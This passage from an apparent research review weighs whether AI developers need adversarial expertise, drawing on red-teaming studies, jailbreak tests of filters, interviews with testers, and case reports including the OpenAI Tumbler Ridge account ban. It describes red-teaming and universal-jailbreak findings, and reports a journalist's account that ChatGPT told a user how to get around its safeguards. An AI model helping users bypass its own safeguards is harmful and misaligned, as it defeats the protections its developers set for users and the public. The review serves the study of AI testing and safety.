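Testers have to be told what counts as harm. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions asked for any kind of bad behaviour, while others named a single risk and defined it at length. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the participants from crowdworkers to licensed professionals.

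They then tested how much the instructions matter. They rewrote each of five real sets of instructions to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five AI models, making 22,500 attempts. About 20,800 produced a usable result, and another AI model judged whether each had worked.

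Changing the kind of harm shifted an attack's odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model did (about 1.31). More detailed instructions didn't reliably help. For physical harm, attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time when the instructions named only the general category and 12.5% when they named a specific danger. For psychological harm, the rates were 20.7% and 22.7%. One likely reason for the lower rate with specific physical dangers is that developers guard their models most closely against the well-known ones, so the models refuse requests that name them.

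Instructions that included examples led to more successful attacks (21.7%, against 14.4% without), and instructions that defined harm led to fewer (15.1%, against 18.7% without). These two results are weaker evidence, because whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, and those originals also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger AI attacker, but they didn't test human attackers.

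A red team may report few psychological harms only because its instructions were about weapons. A specialist might therefore help a developer more by writing the instructions than by carrying out attacks. For example, someone who had worked with victims of domestic abuse could name harms that an engineer wouldn't think to include, and could do it in an afternoon as an outside adviser.

### Specialists and non-specialists

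None of these trials compares specialists with non-specialists. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed differ in who took part, but also in their targets, instructions, time limits and pay. The review's labels are also unreliable, since it lists Anthropic's first trial among those that used subject experts, although the participants included newcomers. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker's expertise fixed in their own simulations.

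The closest thing to a comparison is a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. When paid participants attacked the version with a low-compute filter followed by a better one, they found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as the unguarded model's. Expert red teamers working outside that programme did find universal jailbreaks, but Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The experts' success might be due to their skill, their tools or the time they spent. Their skill was also in attacking AI models, which is different from knowing about weapons.

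A direct comparison would randomly assign the same task to four groups: people who know the dangerous subject, people who know how to attack AI models, people who know both and people who know neither. Everyone would get the same system, questions, instructions, tools, hours and pay, and no feedback from a grader. Subject experts who didn't know which group had produced an answer would judge whether it was really dangerous.

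Such a trial would need many participants if few of them succeed. In the public challenge, 4 of 339 participants (about 1.2%) passed all eight questions. At that rate, a trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that specialists succeed twice as often. If the success rates were 10% and 20%, about 200 in each group would be enough. Researchers could therefore use a weaker filter, or count how many questions each person passes instead of counting only the people who pass all eight.

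That trial would compare attackers, but the individual, team and access claims are about designers. For filters, the first section's comparison of teams would take much less work with Anthropic's method, because everything after writing the rules is largely automatic. Teams with a specialist, teams that could only telephone one and teams with no specialist would each write rules for the same subject. The researchers would then use the same process to build a filter from each set of rules, attack all the filters with the same prompts, and count the successful attacks and the harmless questions refused.

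If the teams with a telephone did as well as those with a specialist, that would be good evidence for the access claim, at least for filters. It would be weaker evidence about the individual claim, because every team would know from the start that the subject was dangerous and so would have a reason to ask for help.

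## Interviews and surveys with developers and red teamers

Researchers rely mostly on interviews and surveys to learn who in an ordinary company has adversarial expertise and whether anyone acts on what those people find. Tests of filters and audits provide little evidence on either question.

Early studies found that machine-learning engineers knew little about attacks on their own systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems. Boenisch and colleagues (2021) called their survey of practitioners *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and concluded that ignorance was only part of the explanation, because companies' structures and goals also favoured other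 work over defences. The more recent studies also raise the question of whether developers lack knowledge or influence.

### Red teamers and their managers

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with testers. They included red teamers at technology companies and outsourcing firms, engineers who tested on top of their main job, and five university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had done this work for less than a year. Only one was a domain expert, in risk and crisis management.

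In several of these jobs, someone else had already decided what counted as harm. At a social media company, four team members each monitored a different part of a keyword list, and the team discussed nothing beyond it. The risk expert wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. Applying such a list takes very little adversarial expertise, and checking for listed terms misses harmful answers written in ordinary words. When Ren and colleagues asked the red teamers whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers such as "teenagers" or "consumers". Few had used any research on real users, though one company recruited unusually aggressive users to attack the system alongside its professionals.

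Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees said it began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when a serious finding is expensive to act on. A red teamer at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another red teamer and his colleagues found that they could interfere with a weather prediction system. Managers first saw promotional value in the fake disaster reports the team had produced, then angrily ordered the team to stop. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it.

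This red team had enough expertise to find the flaw. The people who designed the architecture may have lacked that expertise, in which case the story gives some support to the individual claim. But another specialist would have made little difference at the online shop that, according to an engineer there, aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry on AI safety because regulators would go after the worst.

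The red teams also had little standing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. But her team's early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required, which put pressure on the company. Outside standards may therefore give testers some influence.

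One researcher thought that in-house red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws where those colleagues expect them to look. Outside psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot knew their questionnaires well but didn't know how such systems work, and users lost patience with questions that are normal in a clinic. A developer who consults outside experts may still need someone on the team who can adapt their advice.

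### The people who write the tests

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, studied people who build or reuse the collections of prompts that developers use to attack language models. They invited 76 practitioners and interviewed the 22 who accepted. All 22 had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and only three came from industry.

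Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming mainly as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, and the other two saw it mainly as detecting bad content. Those who reused an existing collection of prompts usually adopted its definition of harm. One of them concentrated on requests for help with illegal acts because he thought these were more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, whose team was building a collection about social stigmas, asked people and read papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked.

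Some interviewees recognized the limits of their knowledge. One said that machines can't reliably judge an answer about making poison gas, and that a professional would have to check it. Another pointed out that a chatbot that responds to a question about bombs with made-up instructions has broken its rules but may not have helped anyone. Counting such made-up answers as successful attacks would overstate how much the chatbot helps people cause harm.

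None of the 22 had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming. But one had worked with biologists on drug discovery and another with cognitive scientists on a different project, so at least two could apparently have consulted outsiders on some subjects. They may have lacked the money or time to do so for red teaming, or seen no need, which would count against the access claim.

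According to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), companies increasingly assign red teaming to policy analysts, subject experts and product managers, who may not know the terms used for attacks on language models.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues learned less about what companies do with the results, because few of their interviewees worked at one. Several interviewees wanted to fix the weaknesses they found, but one complained that many attacks capture only narrow behaviours and so are a poor basis for fixes. One lab lost access to OpenAI's models after OpenAI flagged the lab's red-teaming work as a breach of the terms of use.

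### From finding a flaw to fixing it

The two studies point to different obstacles. The people who wrote test sets mostly lacked knowledge of the subjects they were testing, while many of the red teamers in China lacked the influence to get their findings acted on. Both matter, because a company has to find a flaw before it can fix it. If *f* is the share of serious flaws that testers find and *g* the share of those that the company then fixes, the share fixed is

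*f* × *g*

Suppose testers find 40% of the serious flaws and the company fixes a quarter of those, or 10% of the total. Hiring a specialist who doubles the number found would raise the share fixed to 20%, while fixing everything the existing testers found would raise it to 40%. These numbers are invented, and neither study measured *f* or *g*. A company deciding whether to hire another specialist could start by checking how many of last year's findings are still open.

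Majumdar and colleagues recommend that companies track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. Without these steps, they argue, red teaming is performative. Ren and colleagues want testing to begin while the design is still easy to change. Starting early might help with both obstacles, since a tester who sees the early plans can also tell the designers what they have overlooked.

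### What the work costs people

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* describes how testers may have to take on the persona of someone like a harasser or a terrorist, invent a plan that this person might use against the system, and judge the result.

 The paper, published in December 2024, adds that there was still little empirical research on how this affects them.

Some of the best evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red teamed AI systems in mid-2023, and interviewed 22. Some described moral injury, the guilt or shame that comes from acting against one's moral beliefs. People could feel worse about themselves the better they were at getting a model to produce harmful text. One interviewee had read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk, then shared that language with the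 team.

On average, though, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Those who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse, but the correlation (0.43) doesn't show that the work was the cause. Only nine of the 67 respondents did any red teaming, so the averages mostly describe moderators and labellers. The red teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on harmful material, in stretches of about an hour and a half a day, compared with three and a half hours a day for the whole group.

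*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing an attacker can do harm that seeing bad material doesn't. It cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. Participants showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and some stress even when she communicated only by text, the condition closest to testing a chatbot. The paper also cites actors who took on their characters' symptoms, and moderators who adopted fringe views from the material they reviewed. The moderators give slight support to the worry that adversarial work changes people's character, though they didn't play attackers. The paper acknowledges that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks.

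They propose protections borrowed from other professions:

- Actors use "de-roling" routines to separate themselves from a part. A red teamer could use a different account or chat program for attacks, and discuss afterwards how it felt to play the attacker.
- Companies could pay current and former red teamers to support their colleagues, and could vary people's assignments.
- A professional body could help contractors get health insurance, which many of them lack.
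- Companies could tell red teamers which safety features resulted from their work.

Nobody has shown that these measures work for red teamers. In one study of moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, but using mental health services was not. Access to a therapist may not be enough, since only five of the nine red teamers in the *AURA* survey had used the professional support available to them. Most companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal support. One interviewee in that study said her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men had complained or left.

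These drawbacks are a reason not to make every designer play an attacker, but they are a weaker objection to teaching every designer to recognise common attacks, which requires far less exposure to harmful material.

### Whether automation would spare them

If red teamers' distress comes from writing and reading harmful material, a company could have programs do more of that work. One red teamer in the *AURA* interviews found even a prepared list of prompts reassuring, because he hadn't come up with them himself. Automation is also cheaper and can handle more material. An interviewee in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read.

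Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that automation should support experts rather than replace them. They point to social media, where companies automated moderation partly to cut costs. Moderators then had to keep up with a faster process without more support, and false alarms could add to their workload. This is an argument by analogy, and automation might go better in red teaming. Their suggestions include programs that write variations on an expert's prompts, and tools that turn realistic images into drawings to make them less distressing to review.

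Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools, and 11 had high hopes for them but didn't rely on those available. One researcher said a tool has nothing to learn from until specialists in each field supply the first examples and principles, a problem he called the "cold-start". Anthropic's filters started this way, from rules that people wrote. Someone may also have to label harmful material to train a tool meant to spare others from seeing it. Pendse and colleagues add that automation could leave people with the most disturbing cases, because the programs handle those worst.

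Automation therefore seems likely to reduce the number of people who need adversarial expertise, but not eliminate the need. A few specialists could write the examples for many products, which favours the team claim or the access claim over the individual claim.

### How far to trust these accounts

A single honest account can show that something happens. For example, if one capable red team found a serious flaw and its managers ordered it to stop, having specialists isn't always enough. Interviews can also suggest explanations that a trial would miss, such as a boss hinting that the defenders should win.

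These studies are much worse at showing how common a problem is. The 22 practitioners weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, finding none who collaborated with outside experts would be compatible with about one practitioner in eight doing so. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, and 13 didn't take part. Ren and colleagues asked their first interviewees to suggest others, who may have shared their complaints. Confidentiality agreements also keep some people from talking, and those at the companies with the most dangerous findings may have the most to hide.

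The accounts are also one-sided, since the managers who overruled the red teamers might have described the same events differently. Self-report has a more serious problem as evidence for the claim about individuals, because a designer who can't recognise a danger can't tell an interviewer that she missed it.

Company records could answer some of these questions better than interviews or surveys. A log of reported flaws might show who found each one, how serious it was, and how long it stayed open. A researcher with access to such logs at several companies could check whether specialists find flaws that other staff miss, and whether anyone fixes them.

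## Case reports in which developers lacked knowledge of misuse or violence

Developers sometimes discover what they overlooked, and a few have said so publicly. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses AI to look for new drugs, typically for rare diseases. In 2021 its researchers spoke at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference series on how new science might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The organisers had asked them how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery.

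In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and three co-authors admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us." They were vaguely aware of concerns about work with pathogens and toxic chemicals, but assumed these didn't apply to them because they worked mainly on computers. Even the company's projects on Ebola and neurotoxins, and its published models for predicting toxicity, had not made them think about misuse.

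To prepare the talk, Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina changed the company's drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Ekins had expected a few molecules that looked like VX. He told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

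### A question nobody had asked

Ekins and Urbina had plenty of technical knowledge. They predicted toxicity professionally, and they saw the danger in the results as soon as they looked at them. They also thought of the experiment quickly, as the deadline for the talk approached. But until the invitation came, they had never asked how their software could do harm. They lacked the security mindset, which takes no special knowledge of weapons. The case is therefore weak evidence that a drug-design company needs a weapons chemist on its staff, since an invitation from a conference organiser was enough to make them consider misuse.

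This case also poses a problem for the access claim. The company could presumably have consulted a chemical weapons expert at any time, but it had no reason to look for one. The outsiders approached the company, and they might easily have invited someone else.

A company can require somebody to ask about misuse before each project starts, instead of relying on its designers' habits. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, report that many participants in the Swiss conferences rethought their work when somebody asked them what harm it could do. They found that researchers' lack of awareness was often a bigger problem than their intentions. All four authors work for the institutions that run the conferences, and one of them also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so they have some reason to think well of the exercise. But asking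 the question takes so little effort that a company could adopt the practice on fairly weak evidence.

In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans puts more of the blame on institutions. He argues that nobody trains or rewards scientists to think about the social consequences of their work, so they depend on luck to learn of new threats. He adds that American officials who oversee biology focus mostly on research they already know to be worrying. A company that designs molecules on a computer was unlikely to get much attention. On this view, a course for designers would help only if their employers also gave them time and credit for using what they learned.

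### What the researchers withheld

Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the search, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They decided not to narrow the list or test anything on it, and nobody made any of the molecules.

Urbina and his colleagues left details of the method out of their paper, although the journal's reviewers could see them. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that co-organises the conference, approved the text before they submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then removed more details. Urbina encrypted the list and kept it on a computer with no internet connection.

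Ekins, the head of a drug company, refused to share the list when White House staff asked for it in March 2022, as he did when other scientists asked. A government might have used it to prepare antidotes or to develop weapons. No procedure existed for deciding whether to share it, so Ekins had to decide himself.

The authors mostly wanted changes outside their own company. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) lists some of their proposals, including a hotline for reporting suspicious work, more ethical training for students, and online access to models in place of free downloads, so that the owner can control how people use them. Scientific American also reports their proposals for waiting lists with a check on each user's credentials, and limits on how many molecules one person can generate. Hendrix's *Researchers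 warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* notes that they also proposed a code of conduct under which companies would train their employees and secure their technology.

These proposals don't favour any one of the three claims. A later list of ten recommendations for companies includes both training their scientists to recognise dual uses and consulting outside experts. A limit on downloads protects against misuse even if the designers don't notice the risk, but someone has to think of imposing it.

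In later slides, Ekins asked whether the experiment should have happened at all and recommended weighing the benefits and risks before starting such work. He and Urbina had apparently gone from idea to result within a day, without a formal assessment. The company had therefore lacked procedures for noticing that its software was dangerous and for deciding how far to go in proving it.

### From a list to a weapon

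Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the paper "a little bit too alarmist". Turning a molecule that exists only on paper into a weapon takes a lot of time, money and skill, and scientists who tried to make known agents more harmful very often failed. She compared the 40,000 molecules to lists of ingredients for very difficult cakes. She also told Scientific American that regulating the software could be premature until someone shows that it makes weapons easier to develop.

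Other experts have narrowed the claim in similar ways. Brackmann and colleagues note that an attacker would find it easier to use a known chemical weapon than to develop a new one. Chris von Csefalvay, in his reply *A different shade of grey* (2022), remarked that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents without AI adding to them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect drug-design software, but not that any particular molecule was toxic, because nobody tested one.

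The objection is more reassuring about amateurs than about experienced chemists. It fits the trial in which very few novices completed a series of laboratory tasks. But Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University told Scientific American that such software could still speed up the development of lethal weapons. A government with a weapons laboratory could do the remaining work, though it may not have needed the list.

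Both sides of the wider dispute can cite this case. People who want designers to have adversarial expertise can point out that the team built a dangerous tool and worked with it for years without noticing the danger. Those who worry about spreading such knowledge can reply that the same team, once somebody asked it to think like an attacker, created a file it was afraid of and then said publicly that such files were easy to make. Urbina himself worried that publishing might inspire harm rather than prevent it.

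The two sides are talking about different steps, however. Asking how somebody could misuse the software would probably have been enough to reveal the danger to people who knew this much chemistry. Running the search added proof, which brought the authors a lot of press coverage and a briefing at the White House, but it also created the list. The case is good evidence for asking the question but much weaker evidence for running the search, which the authors defended much as the builders of the horsepox virus defended their work.

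We can't tell from this case how often developers fail to see such problems, because a company that caught the problem early would have had little reason to publish it. No one knows whether the publicity prevented an attack or helped to inspire one.

### The account OpenAI banned

Some OpenAI staff did see a danger. In June 2025 the company banned the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026 the user, then 18, killed eight people and herself. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*.

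UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it identified the account through automated tools and human investigation. The best public account of what the staff saw comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. According to their account, relayed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, over several days the user described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the police, but the leaders decided against it.

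OpenAI's test for contacting the police was whether the account showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

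Plaintiffs in lawsuits filed by September 2026 say that OpenAI staff recommended alerting the police, but that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this.

The Canadian government first summoned OpenAI officials to Ottawa, where Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, wanted them to explain their safety procedures. In September British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised in public, and the company had promised reforms. The province alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered them, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

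Later that month an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and reported that it had given the shooter instructions for getting around its safeguards. Canada's federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If the journalist is right, the chatbot itself also had a fault, and someone who knew about jailbreaks would have been more likely to find it than an expert on violence.

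### Whether a specialist would have called the police

Professional threat assessors usually look beyond what a person has written. They want to know whether the person can get a gun, whether they have begun to prepare, and what has happened in their life recently. OpenAI had the Canadian school shooter's conversations, but police in Canada had much of this other information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that police knew about her mental health problems and had previously removed guns from the home and later returned them.

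A specialist who saw only the conversations might therefore have made the same decision, or might have seen several days of gun violence scenarios as a reason to find out more. If none of the dozen employees had training in threat assessment, the company could have filled that gap in knowledge by showing the conversations, without the user's name, to an outside expert. If some of them did have such training, having specialists on the team did not change the outcome.

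A specialist could probably have done more good earlier, when OpenAI wrote its test. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so the staff may have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent. An expert on school shootings could have warned that a test using the word "imminent" would miss people who take a long time to reach violence. This supports the access claim more than the team claim, because the expert could have given the warning in a single meeting.

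Procedure seems to be partly at fault. Several employees recognised a danger, and more knowledge wouldn't have helped them if they had no say in the decision. If the plaintiffs are right about the global affairs team, a specialist would probably have been overruled, like the Chinese red teamers whose managers ordered them to stop. Banning a user without reporting them also means that the company can no longer monitor someone it considers dangerous, who can move to a competitor's chatbot.

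### The case against reporting more users

The case for calling the police looks stronger after a shooting than before it. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's decision not to alert them "a missed opportunity", though she accepted that protecting users' privacy was difficult. OpenAI argued that an unannounced police visit can distress young people and their families. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police. People who fear being reported may also stop writing about their violent thoughts, including to a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

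A rough calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the reports. Suppose that each report leads to one police visit. Let *a* be the chance that a reported user would otherwise carry out an attack, and *v* the chance that the visit prevents it. The number of visits for each attack prevented is then

1 / (*a* × *v*)

The table gives this number for some invented values.

| Chance that a reported user would attack | Visits per attack prevented, if a visit works 20% of the time | Visits per attack prevented, if a visit works 50% of the time |
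|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

Many people would accept 500 visits to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 50,000, especially if some go badly. If OpenAI had only lowered its reporting threshold, it would have moved down the table, because the extra reports would have been about less dangerous people. A specialist who could identify the users most likely to act would move it up. People who care mainly about privacy therefore have as much reason to want good threat assessment as those who care mainly about preventing attacks.

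It is not known whether specialists can do this from chat logs, and one shooting can't settle the question. The public knows about this account because its owner killed people, and knows much less about accounts that OpenAI closed for similar reasons but whose owners committed no violence. A fair test would give specialists and ordinary reviewers a large set of old flagged accounts, hide what happened afterwards, and ask each reviewer which users they would have reported. Attacks are so rare that even a large company might have only a handful in its records.

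A report might not have prevented this attack either. The police already knew about her mental health problems and had once taken guns out of the house.

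## Case reports in which knowledge or testing of attacks caused harm

In other cases, people who knew a great deal about attacks caused harm by using that knowledge or by the way they tested it. Universities faced this problem long before AI companies did. In 2003 the University of Calgary in Canada announced a course, "Computer Viruses and Malware", in which undergraduates would write their own malicious software.

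### Teaching students to attack

John Aycock, who designed and taught the course, thought that computer professionals who want to stop viruses should also be able to write one, according to Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003). Two groups of antivirus professionals condemned the plan, as Fisher reported in *Virus-Writing Course Stirs Controversy* (2003). Jan Hruska, the chief executive of the antivirus company Sophos, said that people who had written viruses need not apply to him for a job. IT World Canada quotes his view that writing good antivirus software takes very different skills from writing a virus. Researchers could test this by giving the same unfamiliar virus to Aycock's graduates and to students who had only studied existing viruses, and seeing which group built a working defence first.

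Critics also complained that the world already had 80,000 viruses. Times Higher Education's *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'* (2003) reports that a network of antivirus companies saw no need to write new ones to learn how to prevent them. The figure supports the critics, since students had plenty of real examples to study, but it also makes the danger look smaller. If each of the 16 students the university expected had written five viruses, the class would have added 80 to the total, or 0.1%, and these could have done damage only if they had escaped from the class. The percentage understates the risk somewhat, because a new virus can be worse than an old one that every antivirus program recognises.

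*Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003) lists the university's precautions against viruses escaping. Students would work on a closed network in a locked laboratory and could not take any storage media out. At the end of term the university would destroy the removable media and wipe the hard drives. Students would also have lessons in ethics and law. Aycock and his head of department wrote a separate paper on the laboratory's design, *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*.

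These rules could keep the viruses in the room, but students could still use their new skills elsewhere. Some antivirus companies said they would never hire anyone who had taken the course. This policy may have been a poor way to reduce the risk, because it left graduates with fewer honest jobs that used those skills.

The critics made all these objections before the first class met, so they are evidence of what the industry feared but little evidence of what happened. When Calgary later added a course on writing spam and spyware, the response was warmer. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* quotes the head of the security company SurfControl as saying he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how spam works. He ran a different company from Hruska's, so opinion in the industry may not have changed.

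Zouheir Trabelsi taught attack techniques at the United Arab Emirates University and could see what students' laptops were doing on the university's network. In *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks*, he reports that students performed better overall when the course included attack exercises. But each time they practised an attack in an isolated laboratory, malicious traffic from their laptops on the main university network increased considerably.

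The repetition makes coincidence unlikely. It is harder to tell how many students were responsible, because the logs counted malicious messages and one student can send thousands. Some students may have been practising for an exam and used the wrong network by mistake. Even so, the isolated laboratory had clearly failed to contain the attacks, because students could repeat elsewhere what they had learned there. One would expect the same failure at Calgary.

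*Teaching Offensive Lab Skills* combines such logs with student surveys and finds a potentially high risk that students will use the skills improperly or illegally. It still recommends teaching attacks, together with ethics. In *Ethical Hacking in Information Security Curricula*, Trabelsi and McCoey (2016) also want students to practise attack and defence, and propose steps to limit misuse and the university's liability. Teachers who favour these courses have no obvious reason to exaggerate the misuse, so their reports are more credible than the same claim from Sophos.

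A university could fairly easily test whether ethics lessons reduce the misuse. It could teach ethics before the attack exercises to half of its classes and after them to the other half, then compare the two groups' malicious traffic in the weeks before the second group's ethics lessons.

An AI company can't assume that its staff would behave like these students. An engineer who attacked her employer's network would risk her job, but she would also have access to much more valuable systems than the students did. The reports are evidence against the most demanding version of the individual claim, in which every designer practises attacks, but much weaker evidence against teaching everyone to recognise attacks.

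### Negotiators who joined the attackers

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many victims hire an incident-response firm, whose staff investigate the attack and may negotiate with the attackers. In 2023, three people who did this work began attacking companies themselves. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, and Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin were negotiators at DigitalMint.

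The three men rented their ransomware, so they didn't need to know how to write viruses, the skill that worried Sophos. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, they promised the ransomware's developers 20% of any ransom. They attacked five American companies and got money from one, a medical company that paid about $1.2 million. After the developers took their share, each man would have received about $320,000. Prosecutors stressed the men's specialist skills, which may well have helped. But many of the developers' other customers presumably had no career in security, since the ransomware hit more than 1,000 victims around the world.

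Martino did more damage by selling information to attackers. He told them how much his own clients were willing to pay and how much their insurance would cover. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that five clients he betrayed paid a total of $75.3 million. One of them, a hospitality company, had him offer $1 million, but he had secretly coached the attackers to keep refusing, and the company paid nearly $16.5 million.

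These clients would probably have paid something even with an honest negotiator, so nobody can say how much of the $75.3 million was due to Martino. If his tips raised the total by only 5%, they added about $3.6 million, three times what the men's own attacks brought in. The tips relied on his clients' secrets and required no skill at breaking into computers.

The job may not have corrupted him. CyberScoop reports that, according to court records, he was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022, while the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* dates the conspiracy from April 2023. If the court records are right, the case is better evidence of whom such jobs attract than of how the work changes people. DigitalMint says it ran background checks and that he hid his conduct from the company.

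Martino's clients had consulted an outside expert, as the access claim recommends. An expert who advises many companies learns the secrets of all of them. AI developers could reduce this risk by limiting what they tell their advisers. For example, a fraud investigator can explain how a typical scam works without learning which scams the company's filter misses.

Clients who know too little may also be unable to tell whether an expert is genuine. Help Net Security's *Data recovery firm co-founder accused of cashing in on ransomware victims* (2026) describes the charges against Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, whose company told victims that it had technology to recover their files without paying a ransom. Prosecutors say it had no such technology, and that he secretly paid the attackers and charged his clients more than he had paid. When undercover FBI agents played both victim and attacker,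 he allegedly paid the "attacker" about $6,000 and billed the "victim" about $13,260. He has not been convicted, but if the charges are true, his clients needed somebody on their own side who knew enough to ask for a demonstration. An AI developer who relies on outside advice about weapons or fraud likewise needs to know enough to recognize whether an adviser has real expertise.

### The executive who sold hacking tools

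Trenchant finds unknown flaws in software, builds tools that exploit them, and sells the tools to intelligence agencies in the United States and four allied countries. Peter Williams, an Australian who became its general manager, stole eight of these tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says the price was up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and that the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. His lawyer said that the tools weren't classified and that Williams had picked the ones he thought least likely to do harm.

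Williams may have needed little knowledge of attacks, since copying a file takes much less skill than finding the flaw it exploits. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is a file of working jailbreaks, which could be stolen by managers and administrators who couldn't have written any of them. Counting only the specialists would therefore understate how many people could misuse such material.

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. The company opened an internal investigation and put Williams in charge of overseeing it. Zero Day, a publication that followed the case, reports that he kept stealing tools during the investigation, even while meeting FBI agents about the thefts. The company fired one of his subordinates, and prosecutors say Williams let the man take the blame. Trenchant had a great deal of expertise in finding weaknesses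 in other people's systems, but it seems not to have applied that expertise to itself, since it let someone with access to all of its products oversee the investigation into who had taken them.

The table gives the charges and outcomes in these cases.

| Person | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Goldberg | Conspiracy to commit extortion affecting commerce | Pleaded guilty in December 2025; four years in prison |
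| Kevin Martin | The same | Pleaded guilty in December 2025; four years in prison |
| Angelo Martino | The same | Pleaded guilty in April 2026; 70 months in prison |
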